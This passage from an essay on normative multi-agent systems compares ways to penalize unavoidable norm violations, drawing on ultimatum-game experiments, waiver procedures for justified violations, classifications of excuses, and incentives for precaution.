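Under all three penalties, the penalty for breaking A is 2 higher than the penalty for breaking B, so an agent already in the conflict has the same reason to break B rather than A. Scaling down the whole penalty, instead of only the unavoidable part, would weaken this reason. If the whole penalty were halved, it would be 2.5 for A and 1.5 for B, a difference of only 1.

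The penalties differ in how they treat an agent who does the best anyone could by breaking only B. Penalizing the total resembles the conviction of Larsonneur, who could not have obeyed the law while she was in police custody. Penalizing only the excess resembles the German rule for a doctor with two patients and one ventilator. A discount might appeal to someone who agrees with Walzer that a politician with dirty hands deserves some punishment for making the right decision, but it is hard to see why one half would be the correct discount.

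A penalty based on actual costs would also depend on luck. Suppose the cleaning robot ignores the broken glass for one step and the person happens not to come in. The actual cost is 1, compared with 200 for a robot that vacuums up the glass immediately. The reckless robot would get the lower penalty seven times out of eight. It seems fairer to compare expected costs at the time of the decision, since a careful agent can act on these.

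### When to measure the minimum

The minimum also depends on when one measures it. Suppose Abel has promised the same money to Baker and Charlie, and the two promises have weights of 5 and 3. Once he has made both promises, he must break at least one, so his minimum is 3. The minimum is also 3 for a man who made the same promises in good faith and then lost his money when his bank failed. If each man breaks only the less important promise, a penalty based only on the excess over the minimum is zero for both.

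One could instead go back to the last moment when the agent could still have met every norm, and ask how far someone who took proper care from then on would have fallen short of the norms. For Abel, that moment is just before he made the second promise. A careful person would not have made it and would have broken neither norm, so his minimum falls to 0. A careful person in the other man's position would have made the same promises and lost the same money, so his minimum stays at 3.

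| Type of conflict | Minimum | Excess if the agent breaks B | Excess if the agent breaks A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumstantial | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Self-caused | 0 | 3 | 5 |

Abel is now penalized for the conflict he caused, but his penalty is still 2 lower if he breaks the less important promise, so he has a reason to limit the damage.

The words "proper care" are essential. If the minimum depended only on what was possible, it would fall to 0 in most circumstantial conflicts, because the agent could usually have done something earlier to prevent them. For example, with hindsight, the other man could have kept both promises by withdrawing his money the day before the bank failed.

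The minimum can also fall between 0 and 3. Suppose an agent could not have prevented the conflict but could have reduced the harm of breaking B from 3 to 1 by giving a week's warning. If the agent gave no warning, the minimum is 1 and the excess is 2.

In Abel's case, this calculation can give the same result as Robinson's proposal to punish the earlier fault separately, under which Abel would receive no penalty for breaking B and a penalty of 3 for causing the conflict. But Robinson would also distinguish degrees of fault, whereas this calculation gives a penalty of 3 whether the agent planned a fraud or forgot to check a diary.

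### An experiment on unfair offers

When people decide whether to punish someone, they seem to consider what else that person could have done. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, studied this with a simplified ultimatum game, a standard bargaining experiment. A proposer offers a split of 10 points to a responder. If the responder accepts, each gets the proposed share. Otherwise, both get nothing. In all four versions of the game, the proposer could offer to keep 8 points and give 2, and only the alternative offer differed between versions.

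| The proposer's alternative | Responders who rejected the offer of 2 points |
|---|---|
| Keep 5 and give 5 | 44% |
| Keep 2 and give 8 | 27% |
| None | 18% |
| Keep 10 and give 0 | 9% |

Responders who rejected the unfair offer gave up 2 points to punish the proposer. They rejected it much less often when the proposer had no choice than when the proposer could have offered an equal split. They also rejected it less often when the proposer's only alternative was to take the small share. This suggests that people don't count an outcome as fully avoidable if avoiding it would have required a large sacrifice.

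Rejections were least common when the proposer had chosen the lesser of two unfair offers, which fits penalizing only the excess. But nearly a fifth of responders still rejected the offer when it was the only one possible, which is closer to penalizing the total at a discount. Those responders may have disliked the unequal result without blaming anyone for it.

Falk and Fischbacher (2006), in *A theory of reciprocity*, describe a similar result from another experiment. People responded strongly to another player's choices, rewarding kindness and punishing unkindness. Their responses were significantly weaker when a random procedure selected the same actions.

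These experiments are only indirect evidence about penalties for violations, because no one in the ultimatum game broke a promise or a rule. Responders also had to accept or reject the whole offer, so the percentages measure how many people punished the proposer, not how severe a punishment each thought fair.

### Waiving the penalty but recording the violation

A system that reduces penalties must decide which explanations to accept. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, propose a procedure for environments in which people and software agents act under the same rules. It distinguishes four kinds of intentional violation:

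- Direct violation: a driverless taxi speeds on an empty road to arrive sooner. The institution penalises it and may improve its monitoring.
- Justified exception: the taxi speeds because its passenger has a medical emergency. The institution waives or reduces the penalty.
- Civil disobedience: activists openly post banned images about breast cancer and breastfeeding to get the ban changed. The institution penalises them but also records their protest as a reason to review the rule.
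- Trolling: the owner of a car has it speed everywhere to show that fines don't matter to the rich. The institution penalises this and ignores it when reviewing the rule.

Slavkovik and colleagues keep the norms separate from the policy for enforcing them. When the taxi speeds to help its passenger, the record shows both the violation and the waived penalty, and the speed limit doesn't change. The institution can waive a penalty only if the agent has offered a justification, the institution has checked it, and the enforcement policy allows waivers in such cases. The policy could use any of the formulas above to set a reduced penalty, although Slavkovik and colleagues do not propose a formula.

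The procedure first works out which norms apply and resolves conflicts between them where it can, so some conflicts never reach this stage. If the norms give emergencies priority over speed limits, the limit may not apply to the taxi, in which case there is no violation to record. Whether the taxi has a clean record or a waived violation can therefore depend on where the designer wrote the exception. A designer who thinks that defeated obligations still matter, as Ross did, has a reason to prefer the waiver.

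Boella, van der Torre and Villata (2009), in *Representing Excuses in Social Dependence Networks*, provide a finer classification of explanations. They distinguish five types of excuse, which the speeding taxi can illustrate:

- Epistemic: the agent lacked relevant knowledge. The taxi had no way of knowing that the limit had changed.
- Power-based: the agent was unable to comply. The taxi's brakes failed.
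- Norm-based: a conflicting norm took priority. The taxi was taking a sick passenger to hospital.
- Counts-as: the agent disputes whether the norm covers what happened. The taxi's operator argues that the road lies outside the restricted zone.
- Social: other agents do the same. Every other taxi speeds there too.

In legal terms, a norm-based excuse is usually a justification. Norm-based and power-based excuses directly concern the unavoidable minimum, while an epistemic excuse concerns what a careful agent would have done. A counts-as excuse is a claim that there was no violation to measure. A social excuse doesn't show that the violation was unavoidable, since a taxi can slow down even if the others don't.

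Boella and colleagues judge excuses by whether they preserve other agents' trust, and suggest that norm-based excuses do this better than counts-as excuses. This is plausible, since an agent that breaks one norm to follow another still takes norms seriously.

But even a good justification may not fully restore trust. Nardin, Balke-Visser and colleagues, in *Classifying sanctions and designing a conceptual sanctioning process model for socio-technical systems*, imagine three neighbours who agree to pool their spare solar power and sell it. One of them, John, has to bring his sick mother home, and she needs equipment that uses a lot of electricity, so he finds a friend to supply his share. The other two might praise him, or accept that he acted properly and still decide not to rely on him again. That decision could hurt John as much as a fine, even if it expresses no blame.

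### False claims of unavoidability

If unavoidable violations carry smaller penalties, agents have a reason to claim that they had no choice. Slavkovik and colleagues therefore treat an intentional violation as a direct one, with the usual penalty, unless the institution has confirmed the agent's justification. The justification must be relevant, fit the recorded account of events and not contradict reliable evidence.

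This protects the institution less than it seems to, because a false but plausible claim can pass all three checks when there is no evidence either way. Requiring positive proof would catch more liars, but it would also penalise honest agents who can't provide it. Slavkovik and colleagues assume for now that the institution makes no mistakes, and leave the right to contest its decisions for later work.

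An extra penalty for lying can help deter false claims that a breach was unavoidable. Suppose an agent breaks norm B when it could have met both norms, and the institution has a one in four chance of detecting a false claim. If the agent is honest, its penalty is 3. If it lies under an excess-only penalty, it receives no penalty three times out of four, and otherwise receives 3 plus the extra penalty. The extra penalty must be more than 9 for lying to have a higher expected penalty than honesty. With a discount of one half, a successful lie reduces the penalty by only 1.5, so an extra penalty above 4.5 is enough.

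The total penalty removes this temptation, because nobody gains by claiming that a violation was unavoidable. But it does not distinguish honest agents who had no choice from those who did. An investigation like the one in *Rogers* may be better when the stakes are high enough to justify it.

### Incentives to prevent conflicts

People may also take less care to avoid conflicts if they expect no penalty for the unavoidable part. Mary, one of John's neighbours, did not have her solar panels serviced as the manufacturer recommended. They broke down during another of the group's joint sales, and the neighbours received a lower price for their power. Once the panels had broken down, Mary could not supply her share, but she could have had them serviced earlier.

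Suppose servicing the panels costs 1 and reduces the chance that Mary will have to break a norm with a penalty of 3 from 50% to 10%. If she is penalized for the total, servicing saves her 1.2 on average (40% of 3), so it is worth doing. If she is penalized only for the excess, measured after the panels have failed, servicing saves her nothing. With a discount of one half, servicing saves her 0.6, which is less than it costs.

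Measuring the minimum from the earlier moment restores the incentive. A careful owner would have had the panels serviced, so if Mary neglects this, her penalty is 3 whenever they fail, or 1.5 on average. If she has them serviced and they fail anyway, she gets no penalty.

Limiting the penalty to what was avoidable works only if whoever sets it can tell which precautions a careful person would take. Basing the penalty on the total, including what was unavoidable, also encourages precautions that only the agent knows about. That is the best argument for doing so, and it resembles the case for strict liability in food safety. But it does not encourage care in people who had no precaution to take. Where someone has suffered a loss, compensation can provide a similar incentive without punishing anyone, as when the shipowner paid for the damaged dock.

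Sometimes the person who breaks a norm is not the one who could have prevented the conflict. Fining the only doctor on duty at night won't bring a second doctor to the hospital. A record of waived violations would be more useful, because it would show managers how often one doctor had to choose between patients. Slavkovik and colleagues' procedure records waivers, but only civil disobedience automatically triggers a review of the rules. It would be sensible to review them when the same conflict keeps happening, too.

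### Norms that cannot be compared

A penalty based on weights requires a number for every violation. Hatschka and colleagues note that their method makes all obligations comparable, which may not suit every set of norms. For example, there are no obvious numbers for what Sartre's student owes his mother and his country.

An ordering that leaves some violations uncompared avoids inventing numbers, but turning it into levels can add comparisons that nobody made. Suppose an army treats revealing secret information as worse than revealing restricted information, and ranks neither against leaving a guard post. Gasparini and colleagues' numbering puts revealing only restricted information and only leaving the post at level 2. It puts revealing only secret information at level 3, because that is worse than one of the outcomes at level 2. A soldier who revealed a secret would then seem to have done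 worse than one who left the post, although the army never compared these violations. A penalty should therefore depend on the ordering itself and not on the level numbers.

Both measures also handle combinations of violations poorly. Gasparini and colleagues point out that two violations may each be moderate but much worse together. For example, if a storeroom has two locks, leaving one open may do no harm, while leaving both open lets in a thief. Adding the two violations' weights would understate the damage. A designer could give the combination its own weight, but would have to anticipate it.

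A limited version of the excess-only penalty avoids these difficulties. It penalises an agent only if some available option was clearly better according to the ordering. If the student joins the fight, he incurs no penalty for leaving his mother, because neither duty ranks above the other. But if he could have written to her from the army and never did, he is penalised, because he neglected her more than joining the fight required. We can judge this without comparing family and country.
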